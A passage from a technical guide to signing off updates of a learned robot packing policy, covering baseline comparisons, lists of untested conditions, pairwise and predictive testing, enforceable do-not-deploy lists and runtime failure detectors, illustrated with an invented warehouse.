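The regression that ordinary testing could not prove is now a clear failure. This approximation is rough when the versions disagree on so few layouts, so a real record should use and name a more exact method. As with the pass criteria, the company needs to correct for the number of tests only if it may approve some conditions and not others. Dividing the 5% by four lowers the bound for dim light with a sparse tote to −6, which is still within the margin.

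The candidate had already failed the site's pass rule in dim light with a full tote, so here the comparison just reinforces that verdict. At a site that required a lower end of only 0.60, the candidate would have passed, and only the comparison would have revealed the problem.

A non-inferiority test needs more trials than many developers expect. Suppose two versions are equally good and their results differ on 16% of layouts. With 50 layouts and a margin of 10 points, the candidate has only about an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 100 layouts, or about 1,100 if the margin were 3 points. Sujit and colleagues chose a 3-point margin for simulated tests. For π0.5 on the real arm, their 90% interval for the overall difference ran from −3.0 to +4.0 points, so even 400 trials per setting didn't establish equivalence within 3 points.

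Someone still has to choose the margin, and developers benefit from a wide one. *On approximate robust confidence distributions* acknowledges that judgment and the sponsor's budget influence margins in clinical trials, and that too strict a margin can lead to rejecting a treatment that is good enough. The sign-off record should therefore state the reason for the margin, preferably in failed picks per day, and the date the company set it.

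Losses within the margin can also add up across releases. If each of three releases in a row is 8 points worse than the one before, each could pass a test with a 10-point margin, and the robot would end up 24 points worse. The site's fixed threshold of 0.75 limits this decline. The company could also keep one old release as a permanent reference and occasionally include it in the comparison.

### Compare speed, force and kinds of failure

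An update can change how a robot performs a task without changing how often it succeeds. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained Google DeepMind's On-Device model on a humanoid, using the robot's own attempts. They argue that smoothness, contact quality and safety, as well as task completion, determine whether people will accept the robot's behaviour. After two rounds, success at inserting a bottle into a carrier had risen from 70% to 98%. The robot had also learned to retry failed insertions and to push a box into a better position before gripping it, though neither behaviour appeared in the demonstrations.

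Both habits helped in those tests. At a packing bench, however, a second attempt might start just as a worker reaches in to clear up after the first, and pushing items around could damage them. Testers should watch a sample of successful trials from each version and describe any behaviour that the baseline never showed.

| Measure | How to compare it | A misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time per pick on layouts that both versions solve | A version looks faster because it fails on the slow layouts |
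| Force | Peak contact force, from the same sensor on the same arm | Success rises because the gripper squeezes harder |
| Smoothness | Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | An average hides a few violent movements |
| Interventions | Count and reason for each version | The tester stops an unfamiliar version sooner |
| Kinds of failure | Rubric answers and recordings, layout by layout | Equal totals hide more serious failures |

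Some of these measures can improve while others get worse. In Sujit and colleagues' tests, the one-step setting cut the time π0.5 needed to generate its movements from 80 to 50 milliseconds, and the larger models moved slightly more smoothly with it. A company that checked only speed and smoothness would have missed the oven door result.

The success rate is also a poor measure of what a policy has learned. In *ManipScope* (2026), the robot model Motus succeeded in 40% of trials in which it was told which block to pick up, red or blue. When it was given each instruction once on the same layout, it picked up the requested block both times in only 1 of 40 pairs. π0.5 did so in 29 of 40. The packing robot has a single locked instruction, so it doesn't need this test, but a robot that takes requests from workers does.

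The testers can also compare the two versions' rubric answers step by step. In one task tested by Kim, Yeom and colleagues, the robot had to open a pot and put an object inside. On the eight original pot layouts, their best policy removed the lid in 22 of 24 trials and the baseline did so in 17, so much of the difference arose before the robot touched the object.

In the invented example, all four of the baseline's failures in dim light with a full tote are empty grips. The candidate has seven empty grips and four drops, in which it lifts an item and lets it fall back into the tote. Four drops against none gives p = 0.125, which is weak evidence of a difference. But a dropped jar can break, so the record lists the drops as a new kind of failure and links to their recordings.

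### When the baseline is a script, a person or nothing

If the learned policy replaces a scripted controller, the testers can run both on the same layouts with the same tests. They should count every layout, including those the script declines because it doesn't recognise an item. Declining is in one respect better than a wrong guess, so the record should list it separately from drops and misplacements. If the script needs a fixture or a brighter lamp, the testers should compare the two complete systems, each running with the equipment it would have at the site.

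A person is harder to use as a baseline than another policy. The tester can see whether a human or a robot is packing, although a second scorer can judge photographs of the finished trays without knowing. People also work more carefully when watched and get tired as a shift goes on. Several workers should therefore pack the test layouts at their normal pace, and the company should check the results against the site's records of packing errors. A person will probably pack nearly all of the layouts correctly, so the site has to decide in advance how many more failures it would accept from the robot in return for its benefits.

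If no policy is deployed yet, the testers can't check for regressions, so the decision rests on the absolute criteria and the safety limits. They still need to guard against drift, for example by running a fixed reference, such as the parent policy or a simple script, on a few layouts each day and investigating any change in its results. The company should also save the new policy's exact release, layouts and trial results, because this policy will be the baseline for the next candidate.

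## List the conditions that were not tested

The invented company now has results for light and tote fill. Its ODD also covers packaging, item weight, people near the robot and a list of arms, and the trials show much less about these. A table of results doesn't show this gap, because it has rows only for conditions that someone tried. A reader who sees "50 to 800 g" in the ODD and 200 trials a page later will probably assume that the testers tried heavy items. If no trial used anything over 500 g, the reader can't find that out.

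A blank is also ambiguous, because the testers may have tried the condition informally and seen no problem, judged it irrelevant, or never thought of it. Someone who wants to approve the release will tend to assume a harmless explanation.

*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in a scheme for scoring robot models. It prints a dash for each missing measurement, gives no total score if any part is missing, and reports how much of the required evidence is available. A sign-off record can similarly give every condition a status, including those with no results.

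### Four statuses

| Status | Rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The planned trials are complete and the lower end of the interval is at least 0.75 | Dim light, sparse tote: 47 of 50 |
| Failed | The planned trials are complete and the lower end is below 0.75, or a pass is already out of reach | Dim light, full tote: 39 of 50 |
| Too few trials | Testers ran some trials, but fewer than planned, and a pass is still possible | Reflective packaging: 8 of 8 |
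| Untested | No trials | A hand reaching into the cell |

These statuses are a proposal, and the thresholds are the invented site's own.

Foil packaging was the original reason for this update, but the arm tried to pick up a foil-wrapped item only eight times. The testers drew their layouts from the order log, where foil is rare. The arm placed all eight items in the tray, but the 95% interval for the success rate starts at 0.68, below the required 0.75. The sample may also be too easy, because the policy chooses which item to lift and may have left the most awkward foil packages in the tote.

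Twelve successes in twelve trials would put the lower end of the interval just above 0.75, but the testers can't add foil trials one by one and stop at twelve. They have to choose the number of trials before they start, and here they choose 50, as for the other conditions.

The ODD requires the marked area to be empty while the arm moves, so a hand in the cell is outside the approved conditions. It still belongs on the list, because a packer will eventually reach in to free a stuck jar. The list should cover the whole ODD and any departure from it that people at the site can reasonably expect.

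### Finding the gaps

The testers begin by going through the ODD table row by row, marking the values that were tested and listing the rest. In the invented example, the list includes items over 500 g and every arm that was not used in a trial.

Sign-off documents need to record the exact values tested, because a result at one value of a factor is weak evidence about the rest of its range. *LIBERO-MAX*, a simulated benchmark, changes the scene after the robot has started to move, using two fixed settings for each kind of change. π0.5's success rate differed by 35.6 percentage points between the two camera-shift settings. An entry that said only "camera movement: tested" would hide that difference.

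Subtraction finds gaps only in factors that the company has already thought of. To find others, the company can go through a published list of changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes into seven kinds with 21 subtypes and provides 10,030 simulated tasks that apply them. On the original tasks, the success rate was 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, and 94.2% for π0. The table shows their success rates on the changed tasks, along with those of MCF-Proto, a newer policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

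| Change | Example at the packing bench | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Someone knocks the camera bracket | 56.4% | 13.8% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | The arm restarts after a jam | 31.9% | 6.0% | 66.0% |
| Instruction wording | None, since the sentence is fixed | 79.5% | 58.8% | 80.1% |
| Light | A lamp fails | 88.7% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Background | The bench gets a new mat | 93.3% | 81.4% | 93.3% |
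| Image noise | Dust settles on the lens | 75.8% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | A tool lies beside the tote | 74.2% | 68.9% | 82.1% |

The invented company varied the light, which these policies handled fairly well, but not the starting pose, which was the hardest change for all three. The packing policy may have different weaknesses, since the benchmark uses simulated household tasks and the results depend on the robot's cameras. With changed light, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 76.8% of the time without a wrist camera and 88.7% with one. Still, the table is a good reason to put "restart from an unusual pose" near the top of the list.

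*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer checklist, STAR-Gen, with 22 kinds of change. It sorts them into seven categories by whether a change affects what the policy sees, the instruction it receives, the movement it has to make, or a combination of these. A heavier jar that looks the same affects only the movement, while a higher bench also affects what the policy sees. Eleven of the 22 kinds involve the instruction, which the invented site has locked, and one applies only to two-armed robots, so the company has ten to go through.

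Gao and colleagues also compared the checklist with fifteen earlier benchmarks, datasets and policies. Only two considered changes to an object's hidden properties, such as mass, friction or fragility, and the researchers' own benchmark also leaves these out. For a robot that packs jars, these properties may matter more than the colour of the bench.

That benchmark covers 13 of the 22 kinds, with five trials per condition for each model. Every condition would have too few trials under the invented site's rule, because even five successes in five trials give an interval with a lower end of only 0.57. The researchers combined the conditions to compare models across broad kinds of change.

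Neither checklist would have produced the entry for the hand, because both mainly cover differences that are present when the task starts. *LIBERO-MAX* shows that changes during the task should have their own entries. All fourteen policies did worse, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, when the target moved, the camera shifted or an obstacle appeared partway through.

The remaining entries have to come from people who know the site:

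- **Hazard analysis.** A safety engineer goes through each step of the job and asks what could go wrong and who could get hurt. This is where the hand in the cell comes from.
- **Field incidents.** The baseline's intervention log lists events that have already happened at the bench, such as two items stuck together with tape.
- **Maintenance states.** Over time, the site will run the robot with worn finger pads, a replacement camera or a slightly bent tray holder.

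The shift manager should also read the draft before anyone signs it.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose the company settles on eight factors: light, tote fill, packaging, item weight, camera position, starting pose, finger wear and bench background. With three levels each, they give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, compared with 729 for six factors. At 50 trials per combination, the testers would need 328,050 trials, which would take about 228 days without a break at one trial a minute.

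Testing the factors one at a time would be far cheaper, but it misses conditions that are harmful only together. Fei and colleagues applied six kinds of change to OpenVLA-OFT, first singly and then in pairs, and recorded success over 2,000 repeated trials. If two changes acted independently, each would cut success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present:

**expected success with both = success with A × success with B ÷ success with neither**

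With two changes at once, the policy consistently did worse than the formula predicts, and so does the invented candidate. The candidate succeeded in 96% of trials with a full tote, 94% in dim light and 98% with neither, so the formula predicts 0.96 × 0.94 ÷ 0.98 = 92% with both, or 46 successes in 50 trials. The candidate succeeded in 39. A company that had skipped the combined condition to save time would probably have assumed that the combination was safe to approve.

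Pairwise testing is a compromise between these extremes. Testers choose a small set of combinations in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has nine pairings of levels, for a total of 252. Each trial covers 28 of these pairings, and a standard design with 27 combinations covers all 252 three times. At eight trials per combination, the design takes 216 trials, about as many as the candidate has already run.

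This design is good for finding problems, but eight trials are too few to establish a pass for each combination. When a trial fails, the testers have to change the eight factors one by one to find out which was responsible.

Pairwise testing can also miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. It guarantees trials with foil in dim light, foil in a full tote, and a full tote in dim light, but not a trial with all three. A pairwise design for these eight factors can have only about 15 combinations, which leaves out at least 12 of the 27 possible settings of any three factors.

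The guarantee also depends on how the testers define a factor, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If "item" is one factor with nine values, such as "light foil package" and "heavy cardboard box", pairwise testing has to try all nine at every light level. It doesn't have to if packaging and weight are separate factors. Two companies could therefore both claim full pairwise coverage after very different amounts of testing, so the record needs to list the factors and levels as well as the percentage covered.

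Instructions add even more combinations. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) combined the actions and objects in one simulated kitchen scene into 234 possible instructions. Pairwise selection reduced these to 90, of which 87 were new to the policies. Of these new instructions, 24 were feasible, 62 made no sense in the scene and one was hazardous. None of the four policies completed any of the 24 feasible instructions, although they had succeeded in 48% to 92% of runs when the researchers only reworded familiar ones. On 17 of the 24, OpenVLA carried out a task from its training instead. A robot that accepts free requests from workers would therefore need a much longer list of untested conditions than the packing robot. Darwish and colleagues say that no finite set of tests can cover every instruction.

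### Deciding what to test next

The list has dozens of entries and the company has time to test only a few, so it has to rank them. One way to do this is predictive red teaming, which means looking for a policy's weaknesses and estimating how much they would reduce success, without running the robot in the new conditions. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called RoboART.

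An image-editing model first alters photos from the start of ordinary trials, for example by changing the colour of the table. The policy's network turns each edited photo into a list of numbers, and a program measures how far this list is from those of ordinary photos. If the distance is above a cut-off, the program flags the photo as unusual. Then

**predicted success = 1 − share of edited photos flagged**

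The cut-off is set so that the formula's prediction matches the measured success rate in ordinary conditions. The invented candidate succeeded in 183 of 200 trials, so its cut-off would flag about 8.5% of ordinary photos. If the program flagged 30% of the photos edited to show a green bench mat, the predicted success rate with that mat would be 70%.

The researchers checked the predictions against more than 500 real grasping trials, using two policies and twelve changes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The predicted success rates were off by 10 and 19 percentage points on average, though the researchers note that running only about 20 real trials per change leaves a similar amount of noise. In one case, a different table height cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close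 to the table made little difference.

The researchers then collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where one policy was predicted to perform worst. After retraining, the policy's success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. Its success also rose two- to fivefold under other light and background colours for which they had collected no demonstrations.

These results justify using RoboART to choose the next test, but not to change a status. With an average error of up to 19 points, a prediction of 85% doesn't show that a policy would meet a 75% requirement. The method also can't detect changes that don't appear in a photo, such as a heavier jar, and it covers only the start of a trial, before the packer's hand arrives. The result for the person near the table is also easy to misread, because the researchers measured whether the robot grasped the object,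 not whether it kept clear of the person.

Once the robot is available, testers can also use earlier results to choose later trials. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, start with a few random trials and fit a statistical model that predicts the score, and its uncertainty, for every untried combination of conditions. They then run the trial expected to add the most information to the model, and repeat. In tests on three tasks, using 2,331 real trials that varied object position, table height and camera viewpoint, this method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 than random selection.

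That saving applies to mapping where a policy is weak. The chosen trials aren't a random sample, just as in a simulator search, so a condition that looks good on the map still needs its own planned trials before it passes.

The order of the entries should depend on more than predicted failure. The invented company ranks them first by the worst plausible harm, then by how often the condition will occur, and uses the predictions to order entries that are similar on both. The hand is rare, but it comes first because it has the worst plausible harm.

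### Gaps that nobody has thought of

ISO 21448, a 2022 road-vehicle standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't handle a situation. It divides scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The team has identified the scenario and shown that the system handles it | The team has identified the scenario and knows that it is hazardous |
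| **Unknown** | The system would cope, but nobody has considered the scenario | The system would cause harm, and nobody has considered the scenario |

Developers following the standard try to shrink both the known and unknown unsafe areas. They can deal with known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, but they have to discover unknown hazards first. The standard doesn't cover packing robots, but separating known from unknown hazards is useful for them too.

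The untested conditions on the list are scenarios the company has identified but whose outcomes it doesn't know. The list can't include dangerous scenarios that nobody has considered. When the shift manager mentions the glass that arrives every December, the company learns about that scenario and can test it.

The company can use the Good-Turing rule to roughly estimate the chance that the next intervention will have a cause not yet in the log. The rule divides the number of causes that have appeared exactly once by the total number of interventions. If the baseline's log holds 40 interventions and six causes appear only once, the chance is about 6 ÷ 40 = 15%. This assumes that the future resembles the logged period. The estimate also describes the baseline, and a new policy may fail in new ways, so the company should keep counting causes after the release.

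### What an entry contains

Each entry has six fields, plus a status, an owner and a deadline.

| Field | Reflective packaging (invented) | Hand in the cell (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Too few trials, 8 of 8 | Untested |
| Factor and range | Foil-wrapped items, 50 to 800 g, in all four light and fill conditions | A hand or forearm inside the marked area while the arm moves |
| Reason untested | Random layouts included little foil | Testers can't risk a real hand, and had no dummy |
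| Expected exposure | About 40 picks a day | About twice a week, from the scanner log |
| Worst plausible harm | A jar falls and breaks | A crushed finger |
| Evidence from similar conditions | Results with plastic packaging, which reflects less light | A test of the scanner's stop function, which says nothing about the policy |
| Next test | 50 new foil layouts, both versions | A dummy hand at several positions and moments in the pick |
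| Owner and deadline | Test lead, before release | Site safety engineer, before release |

A manager can picture an uncertain success rate more easily when it is converted into failures per day. If the success rate on foil picks is 0.68, the lower end of the range, 40 picks a day would mean about 13 failures. The true number may be close to zero, but the eight trials don't rule out 13.

The field for similar conditions is the easiest to abuse, because almost any good result can look relevant. An honest entry states both what a result supports and what it doesn't prove. Kim and colleagues, in their survey of manipulation safety, call the line between the two the "evidence boundary". Gao and colleagues also found that models' results had an average correlation of 0.84 among purely visual changes, but 0.36 among changes that affected both the picture and the movement. They compared few models,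 so these figures are rough. Still, a good result with a new bench colour is probably better evidence about another colour than a good result with a wide box is about a tall one.

### Whether the list is worth keeping

Developers can object that such a list never ends, because someone can always add another unlikely condition, such as a wasp on the lens or a packer in a mirrored jacket. A reader who faces 300 entries will skip all of them. A company could also use a long list to protect itself after an accident, by pointing to one entry and saying that it had warned the site.

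The objection holds for an unranked list. Ranking solves most of the first problem, because the approver needs to study only the top entries and the company can group minor ones, such as all bench colours, into one line. The company can also set a rule for omitting conditions, such as events that would probably happen less than once in ten years and couldn't injure anyone.

Assigning owners helps with the second problem. For every entry above an agreed rank, a named person has to arrange the test, propose a use exclusion, or write down why the company accepts the gap. If entry 212 describes a serious hazard and has no owner, the list is evidence that the company knew about the hazard and did nothing. This may tempt some companies to write less down, which would leave the site with the same hazard and no warning. The shift manager can keep glass away from the robot only if someone has told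 him that nobody tested the robot with glass.

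## Write the do-not-deploy list and make it enforceable

The sign-off record needs a second, shorter list of what the company forbids, with a way to enforce each entry. Recording that a condition is untested doesn't prevent the robot from encountering it. Even if the shift manager knows that nobody has tried the policy with glass, a tote of glass jars can still reach the bench on a busy night.

"Do-not-deploy list" is a working name, not an established term. Developers of self-driving cars exclude conditions such as heavy snow from the operational design domain (ODD), machine builders state limitations of use in their manuals, and software teams track defects that block a release. The list combines these practices because the person who signs has to consider all the restrictions together.

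### Release blockers and use exclusions

A release blocker is a finding that stops the release everywhere until someone resolves it. For example, if the hash of the tested weights doesn't match that of the file the company is about to ship, none of the results apply to that file. A use exclusion is a condition, task, site or robot for which an otherwise approved release isn't cleared. The candidate's poor result in dim light with a full tote can be a use exclusion, because the robot can still work in better light.

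Whether a condition should be an exclusion or a release blocker depends mainly on whether the site can keep it away from the robot. Suppose the candidate had once swung the arm at the tray camera in standard light, and nobody could find out why. The site couldn't exclude the condition that caused it without knowing what it was. An exclusion that nobody can enforce should therefore count as a release blocker. This gives the developer a reason to work on enforcement, since a reliable sensor can turn a blocker into an exclusion.

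### When a result becomes an entry

The invented company uses this rule, which is a proposal:

| Evidence | Worst plausible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure | Any | Entry on the list |
| Too few trials | Serious | Entry on the list |
| Untested | Serious | Entry on the list |
| Too few trials or untested | Minor | Supervised use for a limited time |

A measured failure means the candidate missed the pass mark, broke a safety limit or failed the comparison with the baseline. Harm is serious if someone could be injured, or if a damaged item could leave the bench unnoticed and reach a customer.

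The last row covers cases such as a new green bench mat. Nobody has tested the candidate on one, but the worst likely result is a missed grip. The candidate can therefore run on the mat while a supervisor stands next to the stop button and scores each pick by the usual rule. This permission ends after 50 picks or two weeks, whichever comes first, and the testers then either run planned trials or add the mat to the list.

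Supervision works only for failures slow enough for a person to interrupt. A jar that slips from the gripper 30 cm above the bench lands in about a quarter of a second, before anyone can react. People also find it hard to stay alert while watching a robot that nearly always succeeds.

The two-week limit on supervised use removes most of the advantage a developer could gain by not testing a condition. If a developer tests the green mat and finds a failure, the mat goes on the do-not-deploy list. A developer who never tests it can use the policy there under supervision, but has to run the same trials within two weeks or stop using it there.

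### Three invented entries

| Field | Dim light, full tote | Reflective packaging | Hand in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Use exclusion | Use exclusion | Release blocker |
| Condition | Below 300 lux on the floor of an empty tote, with items above half the tote's depth | Any product with foil as its outer packaging | Any part of a person inside the marked area while the arm moves |
| Evidence | 39 of 50, against 46 of 50 for the baseline | 8 of 8, too few to pass | No trials with a dummy hand |
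| Harm | About 44 failed picks a day, including about 16 drops | A jar breaks and a shard lands in a customer's tray | A crushed finger |
| Enforcement | A light sensor prevents the candidate from starting a pick below the limit | The warehouse puts foil products in separate totes, and the arm's software refuses their codes | A safety-rated scanner stops the arm |
| Fallback | The baseline takes over | A packer does the work by hand | The arm holds still and keeps its grip on the item |
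| Owner | Shift manager | Test lead | Site safety engineer |
| Test that would lift it | A retrained candidate passes on 50 new layouts and stays within the margin against the baseline | At least 44 successes on 50 new foil layouts, with both versions run | The arm stops before contact at every planned position and moment |

As in the ODD, each condition has to be something that people on site can check. The enforcement can be broader than the condition. In the first entry, the company deliberately hands over to the baseline whenever the light is low, even though the candidate passed in dim light with a sparse tote. Using the candidate there would require a second sensor to measure how full the tote is, and the two versions did almost equally well in those conditions.

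The ODD specifies the light level on the floor of an empty tote, but boxes would soon cover a sensor left there. The site therefore mounts the light sensor on the edge of the bench, notes its reading when the floor of an empty tote is at 300 lux, and sets the limit slightly above that reading.

The foil entry is awkward because the company retrained the policy to handle foil and now can't use it for foil. The entry could also rule out far more than the 40 foil picks in each day's 1,000. If totes hold 20 items each and the foil is spread at random, about 28 of the day's 50 totes contain at least one foil item, and refusing them all would take away more than half the robot's work. Sorting foil into separate totes reduces the loss to about two totes a day. Running fifty more trials would probably be cheaper than either arrangement.

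The entry on hands is a release blocker because packers reach into cells at every site. The scanner's stop function has passed a test, but this kind of laser scanner usually monitors a flat plane, and a hand reaching over the plane might not trigger it. Stopping distance also grows with speed, so a stop test on a slower version may not apply to the candidate. Once the dummy test succeeds, the blocker becomes a permanent use exclusion that successful picks cannot lift.

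### Ranking the means of enforcement

| Rank | Means | Packing example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical guards and safety-rated stops | A fence, or a scanner that stops the arm | Correct installation and maintenance |
| 2 | Sensor interlocks | No new pick below the light limit | A working sensor in the right place |
| 3 | Software checks on task and site | The arm refuses a tote code or an unlisted serial number | Correct data |
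| 4 | Learned failure detectors | An alarm when a pick seems likely to fail | A model that recognises the failure in time |
| 5 | Written instructions | "Do not load glass" | People who read, remember and obey |

"Safety-rated" means engineers have designed and checked the part to a stated level of reliability, including how it behaves when something inside it breaks. An ordinary light sensor has no such rating, so it is acceptable where its failure would at worst cause a failed pick, but not where someone's finger could be crushed.

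This order is a proposal, though machinery engineers similarly put guards before warnings. The enforcement methods near the top work whatever the policy does. A fence, for example, stops a hand even if the policy has never seen a hand. The order of the last two is less clear, because an experienced packer may spot trouble better than a poor detector. Several methods can also cover one entry. Written instructions cost almost nothing to add and help people understand why the arm has stopped.

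### How learned failure detectors work

Developers may propose using a failure detector to lift an exclusion. They might argue, for example, that the robot could work in dim light because the detector would stop it before anything went wrong. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many failures the detector misses.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. It calculates two scores while the robot works. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network on images from successful runs, and the two networks' outputs differ more when a new image is unlike those. The second score measures how uncertain the policy is. The policy generates many possible movements for the same moment, and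 the score rises when the proposed gripper positions scatter widely. It rises only a little when they form two tight clusters, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right.

FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only when both totals are above their thresholds. Requiring both prevents many false alarms, because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene.

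Römer and colleagues set the thresholds with conformal prediction, a method that uses past results to limit how often a new one will fall outside a range. In its simplest form, the testers collect 50 successful runs, note the highest score in each and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. If they set the threshold at the 46th peak, a new successful run under the same conditions has at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. With only 10 runs, even a threshold at the highest peak can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%.

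This guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, because the method never uses failed runs. It holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, combines two detectors in a system called Sentinel. The faster one compares successive movement plans where they overlap in time, since large changes between them suggest that the policy is behaving erratically. This check can miss failures in which the plans are consistent but wrong, such as putting an item in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also sends video to a general-purpose model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests on such failures, the plan check alone caught 44%, and the two detectors together caught 93%.

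| Detector | Missed failures | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | 9% | 35% |
| FIPER, threshold covered by the guarantee | 28% | 16% |
| FIPER, sensitive threshold, alarm if either score is high | 0% | 95% |
| Sentinel, a real robot pushing a chair | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The FIPER rates are averages over three simulated and two real tasks, and results vary widely between tasks. In one simulated task, the sensitive version caught 98% of failures but raised a false alarm in 56% of successful runs. The 16% in the second row is above the researchers' target of 1% to 10%. Most of their test runs used changed objects or positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also trained and calibrated the detector on the same runs, although the guarantee strictly requires separate ones.

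Sentinel detected all 10 failed runs, but with so few, its true miss rate could be as high as 28%. Its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Agia states that the method gives no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that calibrating for one would require failed runs as well as successful ones.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector in which a small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, turns the activations in a VLA's last layer into a failure score. On simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, a failed run received a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This figure is useful for comparing detectors, but a sign-off record needs the miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the site will use.

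#### When conditions change

All these methods have the same weakness when used for a do-not-deploy list. The alarm needs to go off in conditions where the policy does badly, but calibration data is usually most plentiful for conditions where the policy does well.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the *SAFE* failure detector on a real robot with new objects, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. With the π0 policy, the original detector scored 0.41, averaged over a range of thresholds. Their version, trained and calibrated on runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions, scored 0.54, which is still below the 0.73 that an alarm on every run would have scored.

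The constant alarm in that last comparison is harder to beat than it looks. More than half of the runs failed, and the F1 score doesn't count successful runs correctly left unflagged, so an alarm that flags every run scores well despite being useless. With a second policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81 and the constant alarm 0.77. Still, a score of 0.41 is poor, and Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that even their own version may get worse under changes it hasn't trained on.

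A detector may also miss what the policy misses. FIPER reuses the part of the policy that processes images, and *SAFE* depends on the policy's internal numbers. If dim light makes a jar look like part of the box behind it, the policy may miss the jar and the detector may find nothing unusual. Because such a detector relies on the policy's internals, the company has to recalibrate and retest it for every new set of weights.

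Kim and colleagues' survey of manipulation safety distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. By that distinction, a well-calibrated detector has statistical support for its false-alarm rate but only empirical support for its miss rate, which matters more for safety. They also describe intervention triggered by a robot's uncertainty as an immature area. For these reasons, detectors rank below simple software checks here.

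### What a detector's misses leave over

Suppose the developer in this example asks to lift the exclusion for dim light with a full tote and offers to add a detector. Of the day's 200 such picks, about 44 would fail and 156 would succeed. The table applies FIPER's two average error rates to these picks, only as an illustration, because the rates came from other tasks.

| Per day (invented data) | Misses 9%, false alarms 35% | Misses 28%, false alarms 16% |
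|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 40 | 32 |
| Failures missed | 4 | 12 |
| Good picks interrupted | 55 | 25 |
| Alarms for the packer to deal with | 95 | 57 |

The sensitive threshold would give the packer an alarm on nearly half the picks, while the other would let 12 failures a day through without an alarm. The baseline is the better choice because it has about 16 failures a day in this condition and needs no detector.

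The averages also don't show which failures the detector misses, so the record has to give the miss rate for each kind of failure. Four of the candidate's 11 failures in these trials were drops, which suggests about 16 drops and 28 empty grips a day. A detector that caught all 28 empty grips but only 4 of the drops would catch 32 of 44 failures, or about 73%. All 12 missed failures would be drops, the kind that can break a jar.

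An alarm must also come early enough to act on. Sentinel took 9.6 seconds on average to raise one in the chair test, and in one of the real-robot examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the object had slipped from the gripper. For drops, the testers should count an alarm as a miss if it comes too late to prevent the fall.

The candidate failed 17 times in its 200 trials, which is too few failures for the company to show that any detector is good enough. Even if a detector had caught all 17 in time, its true miss rate could still be about 16%. To support a claim of at most 10%, the testers would need 29 failures with no misses. To make the same claim about drops alone, they would need 29 drops with no misses. The site can still use a detector to call the packer sooner, as long as the exclusion stays in place.

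### How exclusions fail in use

An exclusion can fail because the robot can't sense the excluded condition. The foil entry relies on product codes, but a supplier may switch the packaging from cardboard to foil and keep the code. The warehouse would then send the product to the robot in an ordinary tote, and the software would accept it. The owner of the entry should check a few products against the database each month and ask suppliers to report packaging changes.

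Staff may also work around a restriction that slows them down. If each scanner stop means a two-minute restart, a packer will soon discover that she can free a stuck jar by reaching over the scanner's plane. If the light sensor keeps switching the robot to the slower version, someone may shine a torch at the sensor, leaving the bottom of the tote dark. False alarms make these workarounds more likely because people stop trusting the system. The scanner at the invented site normally records a hand about twice a week, so if that number falls to zero while jams continue, the safety engineer should find out how people are clearing them. She should also make the restart quicker, since a reprimand alone doesn't remove the reason for the shortcut.

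The list can also get lost between releases. A developer who retrains the policy starts a new record, and a list that nobody has filled in looks the same as one with nothing to forbid. Every open entry should carry over to the next release and stay until that release passes the test for removing it. Moving the policy to a second warehouse creates the same risk, because someone may copy the weights without the document. One solution is to store the list and the release's hash in a file next to the weights, and program the controller not to start if the file is missing or the hash doesn't match. The controller can enforce only the entries it can check, so the other site still has to install the scanner and sort its foil.

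Finally, the fallback may be untested in the situations where it takes over. The baseline did well in dim light with a full tote, but it started every trial from its normal position. If the light drops halfway through a pick, the baseline may take over with the arm deep in the tote and a jar in the gripper. An unusual starting pose was the hardest change for all three policies in the LIBERO-Plus results described earlier. On a cloudy afternoon, the light could also hover around the limit, causing the robot to switch between versions every few minutes. The site can avoid both problems by switching only between totes, with the arm back at its starting position, and by returning to the candidate only after the light has stayed above the limit for ten minutes. If the light fails during a pick, the arm has to either finish the pick or stop, and the testers should try both.

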